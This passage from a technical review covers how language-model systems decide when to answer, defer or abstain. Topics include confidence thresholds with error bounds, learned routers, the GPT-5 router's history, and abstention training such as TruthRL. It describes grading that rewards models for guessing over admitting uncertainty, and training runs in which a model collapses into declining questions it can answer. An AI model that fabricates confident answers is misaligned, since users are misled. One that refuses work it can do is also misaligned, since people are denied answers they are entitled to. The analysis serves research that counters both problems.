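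A score can also have too few distinct values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that an operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may find no threshold that selects that share. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers. It still looked well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.22 for the probe. But a model that always reported its average accuracy would have no gap and would be useless for choosing answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, stated confidence accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right. The probe accepted about three quarters of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right.

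*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a request for confidence in the same answer could shift the score enough to change the decision, even when the meaning of the request stayed the same. Sampling more answers avoids that problem but doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

Phillips and colleagues found such repeated mistakes in Qwen's answers on TriviaQA. Many answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of these were wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate them from correct answers with the same score. On biomedical questions, entropy scores for Ministral 8B could not bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting almost every answer. Adding a probe lowered the achievable error rate. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that, for database queries written by a model,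 no threshold on agreement between samples gave a subset that met even a 40% target error rate. With a combined score from two separate judge models, the system could answer 27% of the questions with an error rate of 24%.

On questions that need several steps of reasoning, higher confidence can indicate a greater need to defer. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), Lathkar had a model answer from an ordinary text search and tested whether a more resource-intensive search, over a graph of linked facts, would have given a better answer. On 160 three-step questions, higher confidence predicted that the graph search would help, with an AUROC of 0.70. A normal threshold would therefore tend to keep the answers it should replace. Supplying one correct intermediate fact strengthened the effect, and supplying all three made it statistically undetectable. Lathkar attributes the effect to the model fluently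 filling in the remaining steps from memory when it has a partial answer.

This is a small study, and its main confidence score came from the wording of the answer, such as how often the model hedged. The effect was absent on two-step questions and weaker on four-step ones, so it does not simply grow with the number of steps. Still, two other papers found related problems with reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that read images and text, found that the probability of the final answer rises during reasoning at nearly the same rate whether the answer is right or wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its chances on logic problems less accurately after solving them than before.

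Thresholds can nevertheless come close to trained methods. Yang and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning method with untrained scores on mathematics, using Qwen3-4B. The trained model scored 0.80 on a measure that balances "solve" and "delegate" decisions. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. The trained model decides before it solves the problem, which saves computation when it delegates. In a cascade that runs the small model anyway, the trained model loses this advantage, and the lowest token probability comes within 0.04 of its score with almost no extra computation.

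### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator may want to promise that at most 5% of the answers the system keeps are wrong. Choosing a cut-off that gave 5% errors on a test sample is not enough, because the sample may have been lucky. The usual solution is to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate:

1. Collect a calibration set of labelled queries that had no part in training the score.
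2. For a candidate threshold, count the answers it keeps, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability δ.
4. Choose the most lenient threshold whose bound is below the target.

With δ = 0.05, ten errors in 200 kept answers give an upper bound of 8.3% on the error rate, although the observed rate is 5%. A hundred errors in 2,000 give a bound of 5.9%. To promise an error rate of at most 5%, the operator needs at least 59 kept answers, even if none of them is wrong. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so δ has to cover the whole search. If the operator divides δ equally among ten candidate thresholds, the minimum rises from 59 answers to 104.

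*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this kind of bound to any uncertainty score. The bound holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, but a poor score makes the system answer fewer queries.

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses one-way entailment to judge text answers, so an answer is correct if the reference follows from it. In the paper's examples, a version of the method based on exact matching withheld correct answers that the entailment version returned.

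Labelling entailment by hand is expensive, so Lee and colleagues hand-label only part of the calibration set and use an entailment classifier to label the rest. They set the classifier's cut-off by conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to limit how often a prediction fails. Here it limits how often the classifier accepts a wrong answer, and the final bound accounts for those mistakes. Their method can also combine two scores, the answer's probability and its agreement with other samples, and keep an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds.

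The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among answered queries is no higher than the bound it reports. With a target error rate of 25% and δ = 0.02, the system answered 73% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 32% with Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. If no threshold can meet the target, the method reports the lowest bound it can reach. This matters for scores like those of Phillips and colleagues, where confident mistakes keep the error rate above some minimum at every threshold.

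The proof assumes that calibration queries and future queries are independent draws from the same distribution. A new product, a Christmas rush or an update to the model can break that assumption, and the operator then needs a new calibration set. The bound also applies only to the average error rate. An overall rate of 5% can mean 32% on a tenth of the queries and 2% on the rest, so a shop that cares about refunds should calibrate on refund queries separately.

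How correctness is labeled also limits the guarantee. Under one-way entailment, a reply that contains the reference answer but adds a false statement still counts as correct. This risk is small for one-sentence answers but serious for a long reply to a customer.

In a cascade, the guarantee covers only the answers that the small model keeps. If the small model answers half the queries and gets 5% of them wrong, and the large model gets 20% of the rest wrong, the cascade's overall error rate is 12.5%. To bound that rate, the operator has to run the whole cascade on the calibration set and count errors in its final output.

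## Learned routers and deferral rules around fixed models

A developer who wants to improve on a plain threshold but can't retrain the models can still train the deferral rule. Unlike a router, a post-hoc rule runs after the small model, so it can use the small model's answer and token probabilities.

A router skips the small model on queries it sends to the large one, but this often saves little. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per query, the large one costs 20, and 40% of queries go to the large model. A cascade then costs an average of 9 units per query and a router 8.6, about 4% less. The saving rises to 22% if the large model costs only twice as much as the small one. A router also avoids the delay of running two models in turn, and it can choose among many models while running only one.

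In return, the router has less evidence, because it must decide without the small model's answer. A question about a double charge is the same whether the small model then answers it well or invents a refund date. A post-hoc rule may at least detect that the date's tokens had low probability.

### A rule that reads token probabilities

Answers vary in length, so the post-hoc rule of Gupta and colleagues summarises each answer's token probabilities by their quantiles. The lowest quantile is the probability of the least certain token, and the 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the token probabilities fall below. A small neural network takes these quantiles and the sum and average of the log-probabilities, and outputs a score for deferring. Feeding it the raw list of probabilities, padded with zeros to a fixed length, often worked poorly.

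To train the network, the developer runs both models on a set of queries. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the label is 1 if the large model is right and the small model is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, the target is the BLEURT difference described earlier. After deployment, the rule needs only the small model's output.

The table shows how much each rule improved the area under the deferral curve compared with random deferral, on five of the 17 datasets. The small and large models were FLAN-T5 Base and Large.

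| Task | Sum of logs | Average of logs | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | +10.4% |
| German-to-French translation | 0.0% | +0.5% | +3.6% |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +5.2% |
| Questions in Indonesian (TyDiQA) | +7.4% | +3.9% | +2.2% |

Across the 17 datasets, the learned rule beat the plain sum on nine, tied on two and lost on six. Its main advantage is that it never did much worse than random deferral. Its lowest result was −0.2%, while the sum and the average each failed badly on at least one task. Gupta and colleagues say that the differences were minimal where another method won, but this is hard to reconcile with the results on the Indonesian questions.

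The percentages also make some gains look larger than they are. On TriviaQA, where both models were weak, the learned rule raised average accuracy over all deferral rates only from about 8.4% to 9.7%. This is an early result on models from 2022. Gupta and colleagues expected it to carry over to decoder-only models, the design of most current language models, but had not tested that.

Because the right-or-wrong label is the same for pointless and harmful calls, it can also rank queries in the wrong order. Suppose that on one type of query the large model corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 25% of the time, while on another type it corrects 20% and spoils none. The label averages 0.30 on the first type and 0.20 on the second, so the rule defers the first type before the second, even though deferring gains only 0.05 on the first and 0.20 on the second. A developer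 can avoid this by training on the difference between the two models' results, as the translation version does.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the rule some internal states from both models, including the large model's first decoder layer. This raised the gain on TriviaQA to 19.6% and on MNLI to 12.2%, but did little for translation. The rule took only the first token's state from the large model, and a one-word answer depends heavily on that token. Running even part of the large model on every query also takes compute, which the deferral curve leaves out.

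### How routers are trained

Most routers first use an encoder model to turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings. They differ in how they use the embedding to choose a model.

The most direct way to train a router is to run every candidate model on a set of training queries, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict each model's chance of success. The router then picks the model with the highest predicted chance after subtracting a price. Each model needs its own label for each query. If three models answer a query correctly and the developer records only one of them as the right choice, the router learns to avoid the other two for no reason. Shihab and colleagues point out this fault in some earlier negative results.

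RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) learns from pairwise preferences instead. Given one strong and one weak model, it predicts from the prompt how often people would prefer the strong model's reply, and the operator sets a cut-off on that predicted win rate. Hybrid LLM, another two-model router from 2024, predicts how difficult each query is and sends the easier ones to the small model. Both suit a developer who has already chosen two models, but they don't extend naturally to a choice among nine models.

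Nearest-neighbour routing needs no training beyond the encoder. The router finds, say, the 20 past queries most similar to the new one and counts how many of them each model got right. If the small model got 8 right and the large one 17, their estimated chances of answering the new query correctly are 0.40 and 0.85. To add a model, the developer only needs to run it on the stored queries.

### The routing plateau

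In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks under the same conditions, combining them with six encoders. Eighteen came from research published between 2023 and 2026, and three were simple baselines. The main comparison ignored cost and measured only how often the chosen model was right.

The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another, averaged over the benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour routing came second with 76.95%, behind the leader's 77.01%. The leading methods also remained close when a price was added for each call. The best combinations of method and encoder were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

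Some methods fell well short of this plateau. Hybrid LLM, for example, averaged 66.1%, though it was built for two models and was at a disadvantage in these larger pools.

Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to their routers learning mostly which models are good on average, and very little about which model would succeed on a particular query. On a benchmark with nine models, 14% of the queries were answered correctly by at most three models. The routers trailed the oracle by 66 points on those queries and by 7 points on the easier ones, so the hard queries accounted for 65% of the total gap. The routers also chose much the same models for the hard queries as for the others, although the correct answers were spread across the whole pool.

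On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers picked different models for up to 70% of the queries. But the queries that only one router got right were split almost evenly between the two, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. Switching from one to the other would change which customers got bad answers, but would barely change how many did.

Too little training data could also produce a plateau, so Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set for the nine-model benchmark from about 23,000 queries to 302,000. They then retrained eight routers with a larger encoder, adjusting the encoder's weights as well. Together, these changes added 1.24 points on average. The extra data alone added 0.47, and the larger encoder added almost nothing. The eight routers reached an average accuracy of 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing matched that average with the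 larger training set and encoder, but without adjusting the encoder's weights.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, had reached similar conclusions a few months earlier with other models and mostly different methods. Their benchmark covers 21 datasets and 33 models, split into a pool of 20 small models of similar size and a pool of 13 flagship models. In the small-model pool, four of the five routers performed about equally well. One of the four, Avengers, groups similar queries into clusters and needs no neural-network training. On queries that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers chose a model that answered correctly only 24.6% of the time.

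Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from routers comes from distinguishing broad subjects, such as mathematics and programming. If so, a router would help less for a shop whose queries are all customer service than it does on these benchmarks. In the flagship pool, several recent methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did not beat the best single model or reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since Li and colleagues chose it using the test results, but an operator who pays for a router should expect it to overcome that advantage.

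### Whether the oracle is a fair yardstick

A gap of 10 to 29 points looks like a large opportunity, but some of it may be out of reach for any router. Shihab and colleagues therefore place a third quantity between a router's accuracy and the oracle's. If Z is the information available before any model answers, and μₘ(Z) is the probability that model m is right given Z, the best possible router has an accuracy of

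E[maxₘ μₘ(Z)].

This value splits the gap between a real router and the oracle into two parts. Better training can close the part below it. The part above it comes from successes and failures that no router can predict from Z, so only more information could close it.

Nobody knows this value for the full text of a query, but it is easy to estimate for a coarse signal such as the dataset's name, by choosing the best model for each dataset. The table gives average accuracies for the small-model pool of LLMRouterBench, as Shihab and colleagues quote them.

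| How the system picks a model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router tested (Avengers) | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

Avengers recovers only 17% of the oracle's lead over the best single model, but 77% of the lead that comes from knowing which dataset each query comes from. A router could reach this second target, and might exceed it, because a query contains more information than the name of its dataset.

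Part of the oracle's score comes from luck, as when models guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten answers from each model and counting a model as right only if most of them were. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. This rules out one-off lucky answers as the main cause of the gap, but consistent luck is still possible, because a model that always picks option B when it doesn't understand a question will be right all ten times if the answer is B.

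The oracle's lead is still worth checking before building a router, but it is a poor measure of how good a router is. Comparing the router with the best fixed model and a nearest-neighbour router is more informative, and both baselines take little compute.

### Whether reading the answers helps

Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more information, such as part of a model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt. A post-hoc rule already uses such information from one model, but using it from several models at once is harder. Shihab and colleagues tested a selector that runs all eight models in their pool on every query and keeps the most confident answer. On 200 GSM8K problems, the selector correctly answered 16 that the best fixed model got wrong, but missed 39 that the same model got right. Accuracy was 54.5% with the selector, compared with 66.0% for the best fixed model alone.

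The selector compares scores across models, so it works only if 90% means the same thing for each of them. An ordinary confidence threshold compares one model's score with a fixed value, so this result is not evidence against it. Adjusting each model's confidence scale raised the selector's accuracy to 58.5%, still well below the best fixed model. Also, the score on GSM8K was the average token probability, which easy tokens can dominate in a long solution.

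In the same study, routers that read only the query did slightly better than the best fixed model. The strongest router reached 67.5% on GSM8K. The study used too few problems to distinguish no gain from a fairly large one.

The plateau in routing accuracy matters less when the goal is to save money. The best fixed model for each of four datasets averaged 69.9% accuracy. Three cost-aware routers averaged between 70.4% and 71.0% at 68% to 78% of its cost. FrugalGPT, a cascade whose learned rule uses the query and the small model's answer, averaged 70.0% at 62% of the cost. The savings ranged from 22% to 38% with no loss of accuracy, and neither design was clearly better.

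### Choosing a router that meets its target

An operator usually tries many routers and settings, then deploys the cheapest that meets its targets on a test sample. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined how often that choice fails. Their routers could also abstain, and each had to keep its error rate below a limit and its coverage above a minimum. Using stored answers from 19 families of tasks, they built the routers on one part of the data, audited them on a second and tested the selected router on a third.

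In 92% of cases, at least one router passed the audit, but the cheapest router that passed then missed at least one of its two targets in 32% of deployments. Under the strictest pair of targets, an error rate of at most 30% and coverage of at least 60%, 652 of 1,236 deployments failed. Deployments missed the coverage target more often than the accuracy target, so an operator who monitored only the error rate would overlook most failures.

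Cheap routers tend to operate close to the limits, and, as with thresholds, trying many makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose the limit is 30% errors and a router's true error rate is 33%. The router has about a one-in-five chance of passing an audit of 200 answers. If the operator tries ten such routers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

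Picking the router on separate data before auditing it reduced failures only to 21%, and left the operator with no approved router in 37% of cases. When Hu and colleagues instead required routers to beat both targets by a safety margin of 10 points, only 1.8% of deployments failed, and a router still qualified in 86% of cases. A more elaborate method, which adjusts for the uncertainty in each router's results, cut failures to 0.7%, and a router qualified about as often. These routers cost more to run than the cheapest one.

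The failure rates include some noise from the final test, since a router whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would fail about half the time. But the average violation was 3.2 points, too large to dismiss as rounding. Nearest-neighbour routers trained on LLMRouterBench data had the same problem, so it is not confined to simple hand-built rules.

### What became of the GPT-5 router

The best-known deployed router came with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent queries to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured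 correctness.

Two of these signals resemble the preference and correctness labels that researchers use, and have the same weaknesses. Model switching is a new kind of signal because it comes from people using the product, but users who don't realise that a weaker model answered have no reason to switch. None of the three signals directly measures cost or waiting time.

Fortune (2025) reported that users complained soon after the launch and that many blamed the router for poor performance. OpenAI then let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

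On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic model switching for free users and for Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo reported the change under the headline *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, while OpenAI said, according to The Decoder, that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations could be true, because reasoning models cost more to run and take longer to respond. With this change, OpenAI also stopped sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed for them, which it justified by citing its newer fast model's better safety scores.

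Paying subscribers kept the router for longer. In March 2026 it became an optional setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" (Devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026), and OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 still described automatic switching. According to AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, the fast level stopped switching automatically to a reasoning level on 14 September 2026.

OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to merge the separate models into one, and its later products have moved in that direction. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time. Since October 2026, most paying users have had a single model, GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning levels from "Instant" to "Extra High", while free and Go users have had the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In most ChatGPT conversations, the user's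 subscription now determines the model, and the user can choose how long it reasons.

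## Training the model to say it does not know

Thresholds, routers and post-hoc rules leave the answering model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know", so that the decision to abstain becomes part of the reply. The training can use examples that label the questions the model gets wrong, or a reward that is higher for abstaining than for making a mistake.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

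A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess earns about 0.003 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that for every question graded this way, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models know the same things, the one that never admits uncertainty therefore scores higher on average.

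Of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still put "I don't know" below a reply with an invented fact. The paper therefore proposes adding the error penalties described earlier to the main benchmarks. Another specialised hallucination test would change little, since a model that did well on it by abstaining would lose points on all the others.

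### Labelling the questions a model gets wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer every training question once and compares its answers with the references. It then fine-tunes the model on the reference answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model still answers every question, and the system can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

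On three sets of questions with no valid answer, the trained models refused to answer 87% to 99%, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Such questions often contain an invented concept or contradict common sense, so they may be easier to recognise than ordinary questions the model can't answer. Results on ordinary questions were more mixed. Zhang, Diao and colleagues measured these with average precision, which is high when the most confident answers are right. It rose from 51.9% to 68.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model on exam subjects included in the training, but fell from 78.1% to 74.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions from unfamiliar domains.

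The labels depend heavily on how the developer decides what the model knows. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version that samples 256 answers to each question and changes the label to "I don't know" only if all of them are wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time then has a 92% chance of keeping its ordinary label, so the model learns to answer it.

Training on these labels can also make a model say "I don't know" to questions it could previously answer. After this training on factual questions, a model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training.

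### Rewarding an abstention

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes replies with a positive result more likely.

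Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If every reply except a right answer gets −1, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. TruthRL gives the abstention 0, which is above the group's average of −0.5, so the abstention becomes more likely. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely.

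The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also received retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
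| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two methods that reward only right answers almost eliminated abstention, as the guessing argument predicts. TruthRL halved the errors and raised accuracy. Without retrieved documents, it cut errors from 53.1% to 20.5% on average over four question sets, while accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. It also avoided the failure on GSM8K, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right.

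Wei and colleagues also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times. This made the balance of right and wrong answers worse. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model's knowledge changed during training.

### One model, one answer rate

The trained model outputs a decision without a score, so an operator can't adjust how often it abstains as easily as with a threshold. Adding a confidence threshold afterwards can make the system abstain more often, but it can't recover answers to questions on which the model already abstains.

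Retraining with a different reward may not help either. If right answers earn +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions r, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 or +0.5 therefore gives a threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with each of these rewards, but coverage barely changed, at 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% respectively. Across three models and three datasets, the coverages under the three rewards were within five percentage points of one another in eight of the nine cases.

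That would be reasonable if the model were nearly certain about every question, but it isn't. When the untrained model's answers are ranked by semantic entropy, those between the top 49% and the top 73% are right only about half the time. A threshold of 75% should have removed many of them.

The same three rewards gave a wider range of abstention rates in Wei and colleagues' test with retrieved documents (15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%). Prompts can change an ordinary model's answer rate, and Zong and colleagues found that the payoff announced for abstaining was the most effective part of their prompt. Prompts had much less effect on the models that Terven and colleagues trained with a threshold in each prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

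### Why the answer rate might collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for a more extreme collapse, in which the model stops answering almost everything. They treat the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability a. If v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ its value before training and m the expected score for answering, the training signal on v is

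a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The second term in the bracket comes from the KL anchor, a penalty of strength β meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. The reward for good answers and the pull of the anchor therefore both shrink as the model stops answering.

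Losses on hard questions can train a model to decline easy ones too. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, half the questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of answering them correctly. The other half are hard, and its chance is 20%. A right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so answering gains 0.45 on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. If each question had its own gate, training would settle close to the right decision on both types. When the questions share a gate with a limited range, the large losses on hard questions close it for all of them. Average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress in the training log.

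Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions where answering everything loses points. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When the hard questions no longer contributed reward, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000.

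This is convincing evidence that the effect exists, but the gate was an explicit choice at the first token, and Che and colleagues designed the mixture to meet their conditions. (Stopping in the middle of a solution is a separate decision, covered in the section on deferring partway through a long solution or task.) The theory also fits TruthRL less well. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got about 20% of PopQA questions right, so answering all of them would have lost points. After TruthRL training, it still answered about 20% of them instead of none.

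Another of Che and colleagues' results may explain the narrow range better. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight abstain and one is wrong. GRPO's normalised score for the wrong answer is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. A single right answer among seven abstentions scores +2.65. When answers are this rare, the effective threshold is therefore 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose.

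The same arithmetic applies to any group with only two kinds of outcome. A group of abstentions and wrong answers produces the same updates whether abstaining earns −0.9 or +0.5. The difference matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This matches what Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw when they varied the reward. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly when the reward rose to −0.9, and raising it further had little effect.

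Dropping the division by the standard deviation removes this problem but leaves another. Terven and colleagues, who dropped it, point out that if every reply in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so subtracting the average cancels the change. Che and colleagues say that replacing groups in which all replies earn the same reward with new ones does not prevent the collapse. They recommend removing abstention from the model's choices and training the model to report its confidence instead.

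### Separating better answers from better abstention

A trained model can make fewer errors because it abstains on the right questions or because it has become better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two by counting. Start with the questions that the original model got wrong. Subtract those that training corrected, add those that it broke, and subtract the original mistakes that the system now withholds. What remains is the number of errors that users see. Dividing by the number of answered questions gives the selective risk at coverage c:

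r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of answered questions. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. When methods are compared at the same coverage, r₀/c and (1 − c)/c are the same for all of them, so any difference in risk must come from G_ans or G_dis.

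For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, r₀ is 39.8% and TruthRL's coverage is 72.7%. The table compares TruthRL with two thresholds on the original model, in percentage points.

| Method | r₀/c | Reduction from better answers | Reduction from withholding mistakes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average log-probability | 54.7 | 0 | 16.4 | 38.3 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 54.7 | 0 | 32.6 | 22.1 |
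| TruthRL | 54.7 | 6.1 | 32.4 | 16.2 |

TruthRL was no better than a semantic entropy threshold at choosing when to abstain, though it was far better than a log-probability threshold. On average over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of withheld questions that the original model had got wrong was 59.5% with log-probability, 74.8% with P(True), 84.6% with semantic entropy and 84.3% with TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average G_ans of 5.1 points, because training had improved its answers.

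The split can wrongly count an abstention as correct, because it uses the original model's answer in place of the one the trained model didn't give. The error occurs when training taught the model the answer but the model withheld it. Requiring a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues do, would show how often this happens.

### Training for accuracy, then applying a threshold

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train for those alone and use a threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This kind of reward eliminated abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but it does no harm here because the system withholds answers based on a separate score, which comes from either semantic entropy or a probe fitted to the improved model.

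The table gives selective risk at the coverage of each trained method, averaged over the nine combinations. UCPO, a 2026 method, adjusts the value of an abstention during training to prevent collapse.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
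| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model, so training with either method was not justified. TruthRL did better than that threshold, but accuracy training with a probe had 1.5 points lower risk than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

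That lead depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model on which risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models it was 0.30 points higher. The 27 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same nine accuracy-trained models at nearly the same coverage for each TruthRL reward. With semantic entropy, the average lead was only 0.17 points. The two approaches seem to perform about equally well on these short factual questions, and the threshold also lets the operator change coverage without retraining.

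Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made Llama's log-probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who updates a model should therefore expect to refit the confidence score as well as the threshold.

### A trained selector on Qwen3-14B

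Terven and colleagues improved the model's confidence score without changing its answers. They sampled four answers from Qwen3-14B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a small add-on to the same model to predict whether an answer was right. The baseline was the original model's P(True), calibrated on separate questions.

The earlier figures for the selector, 30.9% coverage and 14.5% errors, combine results from two thresholds. Most of the extra coverage comes from the 85% threshold, where the baseline answered only two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%, with an error rate of 11.3%. At 65%, the baseline answered 40.2% of questions with an error rate of 23.0%, and the selector answered 40.9% with an error rate of 16.2%. The comparison at 65% is better evidence that the selector ranks answers well, because the two systems' coverage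 was nearly equal.

When Terven and colleagues used the selector's extra labels to rescale the original P(True) score, the result barely changed, so the labels alone do not explain the selector's gain. The selector had learned something about the questions and answers that P(True) did not contain.

They also trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each. The variants changed the number of replies compared at once, the thresholds shown for each question, and whether the reward depended on the threshold. These changes helped in some runs and hurt in others. All four variants did much better than just stating the threshold in a prompt, but on average they scored below the calibrated baseline. Each run took about two hours, while training a selector took under 40 minutes. A larger training budget might have changed the result.

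The selector transferred poorly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Its average score was −0.012, better than the baseline's −0.031 but worse than the zero a system gets by always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of its answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% gives a negative score. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but the calibration learned on TriviaQA made it too confident.

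Strict grading accounts for part of the loss. Terven and colleagues reviewed 75 NQ-Open replies and found 19 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. After those corrections, the average score was −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector does worse than always abstaining.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy for collapse is to make the model answer every question and report a confidence c, which the operator later compares with a threshold. The reward is

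α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

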